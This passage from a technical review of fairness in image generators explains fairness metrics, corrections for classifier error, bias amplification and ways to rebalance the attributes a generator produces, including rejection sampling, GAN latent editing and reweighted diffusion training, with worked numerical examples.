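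$$(P_{\text{gen}} - P_{\text{ideal}}) - (P_{\text{data}} - P_{\text{ideal}}) = P_{\text{gen}} - P_{\text{data}}$$

A generator can match its training data exactly and still be far from any other target. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) points out that if generated images are more skewed than real-world statistics, the model may have exaggerated the skew in its training data, which would be "bias amplification", or may only have copied it.

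When there are several attributes, the target has to cover their combinations. A batch of half Black women and half White men is balanced by gender and by race, but it has no White women or Black men. Tiwary and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the targets for the separate attributes, which sets a target of one quarter for each of the four combinations.

Adjusting a model to meet a target for one attribute can also change another. Suppose 5% of a model's faces wear glasses, and men make up 70% of the faces with glasses and 40% of those without. Men are then 41.5% of all faces. If the operator raises the share of faces with glasses to 50% and keeps the share of men within each group the same, men become 55% of all faces.

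Calculation cannot determine the target. D'Audiffret and colleagues note that a mechanism able to set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero, and that their method does not establish which distribution is fair.

### Fairness Discrepancy

The usual measure of distance from the target is Fairness Discrepancy, which comes from *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (2019):

$$\text{FD} = \big\lVert\, p^* - \mathbb{E}_x[C(x)] \,\big\rVert_2$$

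$C(x)$ is the attribute classifier's output for sample $x$, a list with one probability per attribute value. If 30% of the faces are men and the target is 50%, the share of men is 0.2 too low and the share of women 0.2 too high, so

$$\text{FD} = \sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} = \sqrt{2}\times 0.2 = 0.283$$

The FD of the same output depends on the target. Perera and Patel's generator, which produces 66% White faces, has an FD of 0.226 against equal shares and 0.121 against its training data.

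FDs for attributes with different numbers of values are not comparable either, because squaring makes many small deviations count for less than a few large ones. Luan and colleagues crossed age, gender and race and aimed for equal shares of every combination. Their uncorrected diffusion model had an FD of 0.308. To reach equal shares, 57% of its faces would have had to change combination, whereas with two groups the same FD would mean that 22% had to change group.

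Papers also compute $C(x)$ differently. Tiwary and colleagues average the classifier's probabilities, while d'Audiffret and colleagues, on their face models, assign each face to one value and then count. With averaging, an uncertain classifier makes the generator look fairer. For example, if a classifier always gives probability 0.9 to the right gender and 0.1 to the wrong one, the average probability of "man" on a set with 30% men is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$. FD is then 0.226, compared with 0.283 from counting.

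These choices may partly explain why published starting points disagree so much. For P2, a diffusion model trained on the 30,000 celebrity portraits of CelebA-HQ, d'Audiffret and colleagues measured an FD of 0.666 for eyeglasses against equal shares before any correction, while Tiwary and colleagues report 0.251. The higher figure means that about 3% of the generated faces wore glasses, whereas the lower one would mean about 32% or 68%. In CelebA-HQ, 1,468 portraits (5%) have glasses, so 3% is much more plausible, and only a very unsure classifier could turn it into 32%.

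Tiwary and colleagues' gender figures for the uncorrected model are also inconsistent. An FD of 0.178 against equal shares implies that 37% or 63% of the faces are women, while an FD of 0.478 against a target of 20% women implies 54%. An operator should measure the uncorrected model instead of relying on a paper's "before" figure.

### FID and its reference set

To compute FID, the usual measure of image quality, one passes the generated images and a reference set of real ones through Inception, an image-classification network, and describes each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

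$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

The FID formula has no term for attributes, but the means it compares depend on them. If men's faces have mean feature $\mu_m$ and women's $\mu_w$, a set with a share $s$ of men has mean $s\mu_m + (1-s)\mu_w$. If a set of flawless generated images is half men and the reference set is 30% men, the means differ by $0.2(\mu_m - \mu_w)$, which adds $0.04\,\lVert\mu_m - \mu_w\rVert^2$ to the FID. The score therefore penalises the change the operator wanted. To avoid this, the reference set must have the target proportions.

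Building such a set takes some improvisation. For CelebA-HQ, d'Audiffret and colleagues follow the protocol of Parihar and colleagues and take 2,500 portraits of each gender. They also need 2,500 portraits with eyeglasses but have only 1,468, so they use some more than once. CelebA-HQ has no race labels, so they take the 2,500 images that CLIP finds most similar to "a black person" and the 2,500 it finds least similar. The people in the least similar images are not necessarily White. The same uncorrected P2 model has an FID of 54.9 against the gender set, 62.8 against the race set and 73.9 against the eyeglasses set.

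FID also depends on the number of images. For one guided CelebA model at the same setting, d'Audiffret and colleagues obtained an FID of 12.4 with 2,000 images and 6.4 with 5,000.

When they reran the method of Tiwary and colleagues on P2, they got an FID of 64.7 for gender, while the published figure is 34.6. They suspect that the reference sets differ. This may not be the whole explanation, because a different reference set should also have changed the FID of the uncorrected model, and the two papers nearly agree on that (54.9 and 54.6).

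### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Suppose a share $p$ of the generated faces wears glasses. The classifier detects glasses on a fraction TPR of the faces that have them (the true positive rate) and wrongly reports them on a fraction FPR of the others (the false positive rate). The share it reports is

$$q = p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

With $p = 0.10$, TPR = 0.95 and FPR = 0.05, the classifier reports $0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14$. It is right 95% of the time on both kinds of face and still overstates the share by 40%, because faces without glasses are so numerous that their few errors add up. Solving for $p$ undoes the damage:

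$$p = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} = \frac{0.14 - 0.05}{0.90} = 0.10$$

A classifier that errs equally often on both groups moves the reported share towards one half. Perera and Patel's classifier, which was 97% accurate, counted 66% of the generated faces as White. If it erred equally often on both groups, the true share was 67%, even further from the share in the training data. Classifier errors could explain the whole gap between the reported share and the training data only if the classifier had labelled a fifth of the Black faces White.

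*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) tested the correction against human labels. Crowd workers labelled about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. In the StyleGAN2 set, 64.2% were women. A classifier that recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men was run on 30 batches of 400 faces. The 95% confidence interval for the share of women was 60.2% to 61.8%, below the true value. Classifying more faces would have narrowed the interval without correcting this error.

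Their procedure, CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), applies the formula above to the average over the batches and to both ends of the interval. It gave an estimate of 63.8%, with an interval of 62.9% to 64.6%. With a weaker classifier, which recognised 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, the uncorrected share was 53.2%, so the generator looked nearly balanced. CLEAM corrected this to 63.6%.

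Teo and colleagues conclude that some published improvements may not be real. For instance, *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* reported a relative gain of 2.35% for gender, while the smallest measurement error in their own GAN tests was 4.98%. The comparison is a little unfair. If the classifier errs at the same rates on two generators, the difference between their reported shares is

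$$q_1 - q_2 = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(p_1 - p_2)$$

so the error shrinks a real change in the share without reversing it.

Classifier error is a greater danger when an operator is aiming at a target. If the operator adjusts a generator until the weaker classifier reports exactly 50% women, the true share is $(0.5 - 0.081)/0.72$, or 58%.

CLEAM needs error rates that hold for the generated images. Teo and colleagues measured them on real photographs and found them close enough for their GANs. They may not hold for images steered with a classifier, because steering can produce faces that the same classifier misclassifies. Only hand-labelled samples would reveal this. Error rates can't be measured on real photographs that have no labels, which is why d'Audiffret and colleagues leave their race figures for CelebA-HQ uncorrected. The formula also fails for very rare attributes. If the false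 positive rate is 4% and the classifier assigns the attribute to 3% of images, the corrected share is negative, which shows only that the attribute is too rare for this classifier to count.

A general-purpose vision model is not a safe substitute for a trained classifier. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Llama 3.2-Vision averaged 77% accuracy when asked about each CelebA attribute separately, compared with 92% for a classifier trained on CelebA.

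### Sampling error

Even a perfect classifier sees only a finite sample. For $n$ independent images the standard error of a share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 10,000 images and a share near one half, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about one point either way. For a 5% share, it extends 0.4 points. A perfectly balanced generator would have an average FD of about 0.006 in such a test by chance. A difference such as that between FDs of 0.001 and 0.008 therefore means little if the images are independent.

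Batch-level methods that work to a quota, such as that of d'Audiffret and colleagues, don't draw images independently, so the formula above usually overstates their error. Treating each batch's share as one observation and calculating the error from the spread between batches gives a better estimate. With 200 batches of 50 images whose shares of men have a standard deviation of two points, the standard error is $2/\sqrt{200} = 0.14$ points, whereas the formula for independent images would give 0.5 points. CLEAM calculates its interval from the spread between batches. Roos and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which suits their independent samples but would be wrong here.

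### Does the generator exaggerate its training data?

A more faithful model won't help if the training photographs have the wrong proportions, but better training or a different sampler might help if the model adds to the skew. Published studies disagree about how much skew models add.

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* has the most careful counting method of these papers. The researchers trained diffusion models and BigGAN on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, and on DeepFashion, a set of clothing photographs. They saved each model repeatedly during training and generated 10,000 images from every saved version. One classifier labelled both the generated images and a set of real photographs held out from training, so its mistakes affected both sides of the comparison.

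For clear-cut attributes such as eyeglasses and hats, the frequencies in the large diffusion model's images differed from those in the real photographs by an average of 0.71 percentage points for CelebA and 0.98 for DeepFashion. For attributes that come in degrees, such as smiling or a big nose, the averages were 3.25 and 4.73 points.

The study traces the difference to the classifier's decision boundary. The classifier gives every image a number $u$ and answers "yes" above a threshold $t$. If all the generated images score slightly higher than real ones, by $\delta$, the share of "yes" answers changes by

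$$\int_{t-\delta}^{t} f(u)\,du \approx \delta f(t)$$

where $f$ is the density of the scores. Take $\delta = 0.4$. If the density at the threshold is 0.01, as it might be for eyeglasses, the share changes by 0.4 points. If it is 0.1, because many faces are borderline, the share changes by 4 points. A drop of four points in "young" may therefore mean that all the faces look very slightly older, and not that the generator has lost some of its young people.

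The researchers sorted attributes into the two kinds by this same density, with 0.01 as the dividing line, so the pattern partly follows from how they defined the categories. But they also found that people mostly agree on the attributes in the clear-cut group, such as perceived gender, and disagree more on the others, such as youth.

The small averages are only partly reassuring, because they are absolute differences, which can hide large relative losses in rare groups. In the figures of d'Audiffret and colleagues, glasses appear in 5% of CelebA-HQ images and 3% of P2's output, a drop of only two percentage points but a relative loss of 40%.

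The CelebA benchmark is also less precise than its 20,000 held-out photographs would suggest, because they show only 1,000 people, none of whom appear in the training photographs. Gender hardly varies between pictures of one person, so the standard error for gender is that of a sample of 1,000 people, about 1.6 percentage points. In DeepFashion, the classifier did not correctly identify any leather garments or square necklines in its validation test, so small measured shifts in those attributes are almost meaningless.

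Perera and Patel, by contrast, report that their models amplified the majority in the training data. Women made up 55.3% of FFHQ and 58% of their diffusion model's output. In their model trained on Black and White faces from the FairFace collection, the share of men rose from 51.4% to 54%, and the share of White faces also rose. The evidence for age is unclear, because the percentages they print for the generated faces are identical to those for the training data, but in their discussion they describe a decline in faces over 50.

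Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. Perera and Patel used the dataset's labels to count attributes in the training data but a classifier to count them in the generated images, so classifier errors affected only the generated counts. Misclassifying 6% of generated men as women would be enough to produce the change in gender on FFHQ. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on real faces, but generated faces may be harder to classify. The change in race is too large to explain this way.

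Perera and Patel's diffusion models may also have fitted the data poorly. They trained further models on balanced subsets of 300 to 10,000 photographs. The diffusion models skewed most towards White faces with 5,000 and 10,000 photographs, where their FIDs were between 89 and 106. GANs trained on the same subsets had FIDs of 17 to 28 and kept the races roughly balanced. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, too, a smaller diffusion model shifted attributes more than a large one. With the smallest subsets, Perera and Patel's diffusion models also upset the balance by reproducing particular training photographs, some more often than others.

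BigGAN shifted attributes more than the large diffusion model did, despite similar image quality, so these results don't show that GANs are safer in general. But after correcting for classifier errors, Teo and colleagues found StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin less skewed than their training data.

The sampler matters as well. Roos and colleagues held the trained network fixed and varied how they sampled from it. They asked a narrower question, about models that take a label or a prompt and about data with a strong link between two attributes. In one set of faces, for instance, most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. They measured how many generated images followed the link. On handwritten digits with colour-coded backgrounds, the same network weakened the link when sampling took few steps and strengthened it when sampling took many. For portraits of lawyers from Stable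 Diffusion, the share that fitted the gender stereotype rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps grew. (Stronger guidance towards the label or prompt also raised it.)

Their results don't carry over directly to a model without labels, but *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* reports a similar finding for such a model. DDIM produced smaller shifts than another sampler on the same CelebA network. So $p(a)$ depends on both the network and the sampler, and an operator should measure it with the sampler and number of steps used in practice.

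A large, well-trained unconditional model probably keeps the shares of clear-cut attributes within a few percentage points of those in its training data, with the largest relative errors likely for rare values. If such a model's output is far from equal shares, most of the imbalance probably comes from the training photographs. A small or poorly fitted model could itself be a major source of the imbalance.

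### When an attribute is settled

Whatever its source, the imbalance appears in a diffusion model's score, which is a weighted average of the separate groups' scores. Each group's weight is $p(a \mid x_t)$, the probability that the noisy image $x_t$ will turn out to belong to that group. Tiwary and colleagues use $p(a)$ instead. They derive it by averaging the clean-image estimate over the attribute values, which is sound, but the average has to use probabilities given $x_t$. A later equation in their paper, on correlated attributes, does condition the weights on $x_t$. Roos and colleagues also replace the probabilities given $x_t$ with overall class probabilities when they combine the scores of separate classes into an unconditional score.

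To support their account, Tiwary and colleagues trained a diffusion model on two clusters of points in the proportion 10:90 and estimated the weights as 0.12 and 0.88. These estimates fit their formula, but they may fit the correct one equally well. The average of $p(a \mid x_t)$ over all noisy samples equals $p(a)$ at every noise level, so if the estimates are averages of this kind, the experiment can't show which formula is right.

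For a single image the difference is large. Take data on a line, with a minority cluster around $+2$ (weight 0.1) and a majority cluster around $-2$ (weight 0.9), each with variance 1. Add noise without shrinking the data, so that the total variance $v$ of each cluster is 1 plus the variance of the noise. At $x = 2$ the minority's weight is

$$p(\text{min} \mid x = 2) = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9\,e^{-4^2/(2v)}} = \frac{1}{1 + 9\,e^{-8/v}}$$

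The table also gives the slope of $\log p(\text{min} \mid x)$ at the same point, which is the gradient a perfect classifier would supply for steering towards the minority.

| Total variance $v$ | Minority's weight at $x = 2$ | Classifier gradient at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.107 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.451 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.858 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.01 |

At $v = 101$ the clusters overlap almost completely, so a point's position is almost no guide to its group, and the weight is close to the 0.1 that Tiwary and colleagues' formula gives. At $v = 1$ the point almost certainly belongs to the minority, and the majority has almost no influence on the score despite being nine times as common. The gradient is weak at both ends, at first because the groups are indistinguishable and later because the group is almost settled. In between, a modest push can still change the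 group.

With a deterministic sampler, starting points above about 11.4 at $v = 101$ end up in the minority cluster, and all others end up in the majority cluster. In practice, an attribute is "settled" when a small push no longer changes it.

The same formula suggests why some attributes settle before others. If the clusters are a distance $d$ apart and the minority's share is $\pi$, its weight at its own centre reaches one half when

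$$v = \frac{d^2}{2\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}$$

which is 3.6 in the example. Doubling the distance quadruples this variance, so the sampler, which starts from high noise, gets there sooner. Attributes that change much of the picture, as perceived gender does, should therefore settle earlier than those that change a few pixels. Real images are not two clusters on a line, so this is only a rough guide.

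Roos and colleagues have experimental evidence for such a window. They added fresh noise during different parts of the sampling run on the colour-coded digits, where the noise level (a standard deviation) falls from 80 to nearly zero. Noise added between levels 40 and 5 changed how often the colour matched the digit, while noise added outside that range had almost no effect. d'Audiffret and colleagues likewise leave the first third of the steps on their CelebA model unguided and begin guidance at level 10. The window therefore begins some way into the run, while fine detail is still missing. Steering that starts after the window has closed must work against a score that already comes almost entirely from one group.

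## Reweighting the outputs or the training data

An operator can correct the proportions without changing the generator by generating extra samples and discarding some of them. Suppose a face generator produces 30% men and the target is half. Of 1,000 faces, about 300 show men and 700 show women. Keeping all the men and an equal number of randomly chosen women leaves about 600 faces, half of them men.

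The general recipe uses the density ratio

$$\rho(a) = \frac{p^*(a)}{p(a)}$$

which is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for men in this example and 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 for women. Let $M$ be the largest ratio among the attribute values. The operator classifies each new sample and keeps it with probability $\rho(a)/M$, a procedure that statisticians call rejection sampling. Here men always stay and women stay with probability 0.43.

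Multiplying the frequency of a sample by its chance of being kept gives

$$p(a)\,p(x \mid a)\cdot\frac{p^*(a)}{p(a)\,M} = \frac{1}{M}\,p^*(a)\,p(x \mid a)$$

Apart from the constant $1/M$, this is the ideal distribution, which has the target proportions of each group and keeps the original variety within each group. The decision to keep a face depends only on its attribute value, so all men's faces are equally likely to be kept.

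This distribution is also the smallest change that meets the target, as *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* points out (its own method aims at the same distribution while the sampler runs). The usual measure of change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. For any new distribution $q$ it splits into two parts:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} + \sum_a q(a)\,\text{KL}\big(q(x \mid a)\,\|\,p(x \mid a)\big)$$

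The target determines the first sum, and the second is zero only if every group keeps its original distribution.

All this is exact only if the classifier makes no errors. If 3% of faces wear glasses, and the classifier detects 95% of them but also wrongly labels 1% of the others, about a quarter of the faces labelled as wearing glasses have none. Keeping only the faces with the highest classifier scores would help, but it might also favour thick, dark frames, which would change the variety within the group.

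### What rejection sampling costs

Adding up the kept samples over all $x$ and $a$ gives $1/M$, so that is the fraction that survives. The average number of draws per kept sample is therefore

$$M = \max_a \frac{p^*(a)}{p(a)}$$

The cost depends on the target as much as on the generator:

| Group and its current share | Target share | Draws per kept sample |
|---|---|---|
| Men, 30% | 50% | 1.67 |
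| Faces with glasses, 3% | 10% | 3.3 |
| Faces with glasses, 3% | 50% | 17 |
| Women with glasses, 1% | 25% | 25 |
| One of eight combinations of three attributes, 0.1% | 12.5% | 125 |

Whether 17 draws are too many depends on the speed of the generator. Kim, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*, generated 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in 7.5 minutes on four graphics cards. At 17 draws per kept image, producing the same number would take about two hours, which is tolerable for a dataset made once. Drawing 17 times per image would be much less tolerable for large images, or for a service that has to answer each request immediately.

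Two variations are useful. An operator who needs exact counts can fill a quota for each group and stop when all the quotas are full. And if the samples go into a calculation or into the training of another system, there may be no need to discard any. The operator can keep all of them and give each one the weight $\rho(a)$. By the usual rule of thumb, $n$ weighted samples are then worth

$$\frac{n}{\sum_a p^*(a)^2/p(a)}$$

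unweighted ones. With 3% glasses and a target of half, 10,000 faces are worth about 1,160, whereas rejection sampling would keep only 600.

Rejection sampling is the right choice when the imbalance is moderate, only a limited number of samples is needed, or the operator has access only to the finished images. It works on any generator and needs no gradients. It is also a baseline for more elaborate methods. None of them can follow the ideal distribution more closely with the same classifier, so they are worth using only if they need less computation.

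Reweighting the outputs is useless when the generator never produces a group, because the ratio's denominator is then zero. A test run can't fully establish that a group is missing. If none of 10,000 faces belongs to it, its share is probably below 0.03%, and making it half of the kept faces would then take at least 1,700 draws per kept face. At that share, faces the classifier wrongly assigns to the group would probably outnumber its real members.

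### Choosing the noise of a GAN

Discarding finished images is wasteful if one can predict from the noise whether the image will show a man. This is often possible with GANs, because a roughly flat boundary in the latent space separates the vectors that produce images of men from those that produce images of women. An operator can label some generated faces, fit the boundary and move any latent vector to the wanted side.

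Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, applied this to StyleGAN2, a face GAN trained on FFHQ:

1. They generated 50,000 faces, scored them with a classifier and took the 2% with the highest and the 2% with the lowest scores for an attribute.
2. They fitted a linear boundary between the latent vectors of these two sets. Let $n$ be the direction at right angles to it.
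3. They moved new random vectors to a fixed distance $\alpha$ from the boundary: $z_{\text{edit}} = z - (n^\top z)\,n + \alpha n$.
4. They discarded vectors whose faces still had the wrong attribute, and fitted a mixture of ten normal distributions to the rest.
5. They repeated this for each group and drew equally often from the resulting mixtures.

The vectors came from an intermediate latent space that StyleGAN2 computes from the input noise, where attributes are better separated. For eyeglasses, the KL divergence from equal shares fell from 0.246 to 0.0006. If the logarithms are natural, the share of faces with glasses rose from about 16% to within two percentage points of half. For the four combinations of age and eyeglasses, the score (which also includes a small penalty for disturbing other attributes) fell from 0.41 to 0.008.

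Leaving out the third step gave 0.050 on the same combinations. That version first filters unedited vectors, which is rejection sampling, so the remaining error probably comes from fitting a mixture to the few vectors that are left for the rare groups. Editing supplies more vectors but puts them all at the same distance from the boundary, so it tends to lose the borderline cases, and $p(x \mid a)$ changes.

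Moving a latent vector can also change more than one attribute. In a GAN trained on photographs where hats and glasses often occur together, the direction that adds glasses may add a hat too. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, correct for this when they create balanced training data for classifiers. They fit one boundary for the attribute to change, with unit normal $w_g$ and offset $b_g$, and another for the attribute to preserve, with unit normal $w_t$. Each latent vector $z$ then gets a partner

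$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w_g^\top z + b_g}{1-(w_g^\top w_t)^2}\,\big(w_g - (w_g^\top w_t)\,w_t\big)$$

The vector in the last bracket is at right angles to $w_t$, so the hat score stays the same. Its dot product with $w_g$ is $1-(w_g^\top w_t)^2$, which cancels the denominator, so the glasses score changes sign. If the boundaries are flat, each pair has one face with glasses and one without, and either both have a hat or neither does. The CelebA training set was extended with 160,000 such pairs, all generated by a single GAN trained on the biased photographs.

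*MaGNET* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) needs no labels. A generator stretches some parts of its latent space and compresses others, and the compressed parts produce many similar images. The stretching at $z$ is $\sqrt{\det(J^\top J)}$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to $z$. The method draws many latent vectors uniformly (250,000 are enough for StyleGAN2), then resamples them with probability proportional to the stretching at each one. The resulting images are spread evenly over the set of images that the generator can make, which forms a curved surface in pixel space. On StyleGAN2 this reduced gender bias by 41.2%.

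But spreading samples evenly over images does not balance their attributes, as Humayun and colleagues acknowledge. If men's faces cover 30% of the surface, 30% of the samples will be men, and an operator has no way to choose a different share. The method also assumes that the generator has learned the surface of realistic images well enough, as *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) notes.

Diffusion models have no latent space this convenient. The GAN of Ramaswamy and colleagues takes 512 input numbers, while the starting noise for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. With a deterministic sampler, each $x_T$ leads to one face, so some noise can be called "male". But the sampler runs the network dozens of times to produce that face, so there is little reason to expect a flat boundary between "male" and "female" noise. Shifting $x_T$ may also take it outside the range of noise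 the network was trained on. The sampling rule of *MaGNET* would need derivatives through every step. With DDPM, the starting noise doesn't determine the face. People who edit diffusion models have therefore mostly turned to the bottleneck activations.

### Training with weights

Rejection sampling discards an average of $M-1$ runs for every image it delivers. Retraining takes a lot of compute at the start but adds none per image, so it is the better choice if the operator has access to the training data and needs enough images to make up for the initial compute.

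If the training images have attribute labels, the density ratio can also be used to reweight the training data. Developers can compute the ratio for each group from the attribute shares in the dataset, then either multiply each image's training loss by its group's ratio or show the model each image in proportion to that ratio. To balance portraits with and without glasses in CelebA-HQ, each of the 1,468 portraits with glasses would count 19 times as much as a portrait without. The model then generates glasses more often, but it still has only those 1,468 examples to learn them from.

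*Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* shows how to find weights when nobody has labelled the attributes. It needs a small reference set with the wanted proportions, next to the large biased one. A classifier learns to tell which of the two sets an image comes from. If $c(x)$ is its probability for the reference set, Bayes' rule gives the density ratio between the two sets for each image:

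$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{bias}}(x)} = \gamma\,\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the number of biased images per reference image in the classifier's training, often 1.

If a biased set is 90% women and a reference set is 50% women, a man's portrait comes from the reference set with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83, which gives it a weight of 5. A woman's portrait comes from the reference set with probability 0.36, which gives it a weight of 0.56. These weights equal the ratios of each gender's shares in the two sets, 0.5/0.1 and 0.5/0.9, even though the classifier was given no gender labels. This works only if men look the same in both sets and women do too. If the reference photographs also have sharper focus, the weights will favour sharp pictures.

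The generator then trains on both sets together. The loss for each biased image is multiplied by $w(x)$, and each reference image has weight 1. The experiments used BigGAN on CelebA, with reference sets between 10% and 100% of the size of the biased set. Compared with equal weights, the method reduced FD by 49.3% on average when the biased set was 90% women, and by 23.9% when it was 80% women. For the four combinations of gender and black hair, the reduction was 32.5%. Image quality was slightly lower. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces.

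According to the paper, the method improves balance between groups but has a less visible drawback. Other variation decreases because the model learns the additional minority faces from fewer photographs.

### Weights that depend on the noise level

The weak point of this method is the classifier that separates the two sets. On clean, detailed images it can often tell them apart almost perfectly, especially when the reference set is small, and its probabilities become far too extreme. Kim, Na and colleagues examined the resulting weights for a biased set of 40,000 FFHQ portraits, 80% of them of women, and a balanced reference set of 5,000. Given these proportions, images of women should get a weight of about 0.6 and images of men 2.5. But over three quarters of the images in the biased set got a weight below 0.01, so the generator learned almost nothing from them.

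Noise makes the estimate easier. It blurs the accidental differences between individual photographs and moves the two distributions closer together, and a diffusion model trains on noisy images anyway. So Kim, Na and colleagues train a classifier $d(x_t, t)$ that receives the noisy image and its noise level, and compute the weight

$$w_t(x_t) = \frac{d(x_t,t)}{1-d(x_t,t)}$$

In a test on two clusters of points, where they knew the true ratio, the error over all noise levels was 39% of the error with a fixed weight from the clean points. The diffusion model $s_\theta$ then learns the score by minimising

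$$\frac12\int_0^T \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(t)\,w_t(x_t)\,\big\lVert s_\theta(x_t,t) - \nabla\log p(x_t \mid x_0) - \nabla\log w_t(x_t)\big\rVert^2\Big]dt$$

where the average runs over clean images $x_0$ from the biased set and their noisy versions, and $\lambda(t)$ sets the importance of each noise level. (In practice the reference images take part too, with suitably adjusted weights.)

The term $\nabla\log w_t$ is essential. In ordinary training the network's target is $\nabla\log p(x_t \mid x_0)$, and at a given $x_t$ the best it can do is to predict the average target over all the clean images that could lie behind it. That average is the score of the biased data. Now $w_t(x_t)$ is the same for all of those clean images. It multiplies all their errors by one factor and leaves the best prediction where it was. A weight on the noisy image alone therefore changes nothing in a fully trained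 network. The additional term shifts the prediction by

$$\nabla\log w_t(x_t) = \nabla\log p_{\text{ref},t}(x_t) - \nabla\log p_{\text{bias},t}(x_t)$$

and the sum is the score of the balanced data. Fixed weights don't need this correction, because $w(x_0)$ differs between the clean images behind one $x_t$ and so moves their average by itself.

An experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, agrees with the algebra. The training set had very unequal classes, and the reference set was 5% of the training set's size. With neither the weights nor the correction, FID against a balanced set was 12.99. Weights alone gave 13.27, the correction alone 11.62, and both together 11.51.

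The most informative results for faces come from CelebA, where the researchers left the training set unchanged and added a reference set of 8,140 images. The target share was a quarter for each combination of gender and hair colour. The FD column below is calculated from the shares they report.

| Training | Women, other hair | Men, other hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | FD | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
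| Biased set, no weights | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 0.245 | 3.55 |
| Reference set only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 0.083 | 2.82 |
| Fixed weights | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 0.148 | 2.43 |
| Noise-dependent weights | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 0.091 | 2.40 |

Noise-dependent weights bring the groups' shares much closer to the target than fixed weights do, with almost the same FID. The shares still don't quite match the target, but neither do those of the model trained only on balanced images, so part of the remaining gap may come from the classifier used to count the groups.

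With fewer reference images, the advantage over training without reweighting is modest. For FFHQ with 80% women and 500 reference images, FID against a balanced set was 7.29 when the model trained on everything without weights and 7.10 with noise-dependent weights. Fixed weights made it much worse, at 11.30. With 5,000 reference images, the three figures were 4.88, 4.49 and 5.50. Most of the paper's comparisons use FID alone, so it is unclear how much of each improvement comes from better balance.

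The extra computation is small. A training step took 0.34 seconds instead of 0.26, the noisy-image classifier trained in half an hour or less on one graphics card, and sampling was as fast as before. One can also leave the diffusion model biased and add $\nabla\log w_t$ to its score during sampling. On CIFAR-10, this took almost three times as long per image, and its best FID was 12.15, compared with 11.51 for the retrained model.

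### Fine-tuning a finished model

Someone who already has a trained generator can avoid starting again by using transfer learning, which continues the training on a small balanced set. Kim, Na and colleagues attribute its use for fair generation to a 2023 paper by Teo and colleagues. The risk is that the model loses the variety it learned from the large set and memorises the small one. When Kim, Na and colleagues trained diffusion models from scratch on small sets, FID improved at first and then got worse, so they had to pick the best moment to stop. A fine-tuned model starts from a better position but may well need the same care over when to stop.

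Newer methods need no balanced set, only a rule for labelling samples. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, look for the model closest to the original, in KL divergence, whose samples have the wanted average of some statistic $h(x)$. For a gender target, $h$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and the wanted average $h^*$ is 0.5. One version of their method minimises

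$$\big(\mathbb{E}[h(x)] - h^*\big)^2 + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

A small $\lambda$ puts the target first, and a large one keeps the model near its starting point.

The squared error needs a correction because the share in a finite batch varies by chance. Even a perfectly balanced generator would show an average squared error of 0.0025 in batches of 100, and training would then adjust the model to correct an error that doesn't exist. Smith and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of this variance. The classifier doesn't have to be differentiable, since the calculation uses its labels only as numbers, but the method must compute the probability the model assigns to its own samples, which rules out GANs. For diffusion models, they use the probability of the whole path from noise to image.

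Their other version gives every image a reward, which may seem to contradict the argument about the batch of ten faces, where no number of points per man made five men the best result. The KL term makes the difference. If each man earns $r$ points and the model pays for its distance from the original, the best distribution is proportional to $p(x)e^{r}$ for men and $p(x)$ for women. Starting from 30% men, the new share is

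$$\frac{0.3\,e^r}{0.3\,e^r + 0.7}$$

which equals one half when $e^r = 7/3$. That is also the density ratio for men divided by the ratio for women, so the result is the distribution that rejection sampling produces. But one has to know the generator's current proportions to choose $r$, and they are a fact about the whole population of samples.

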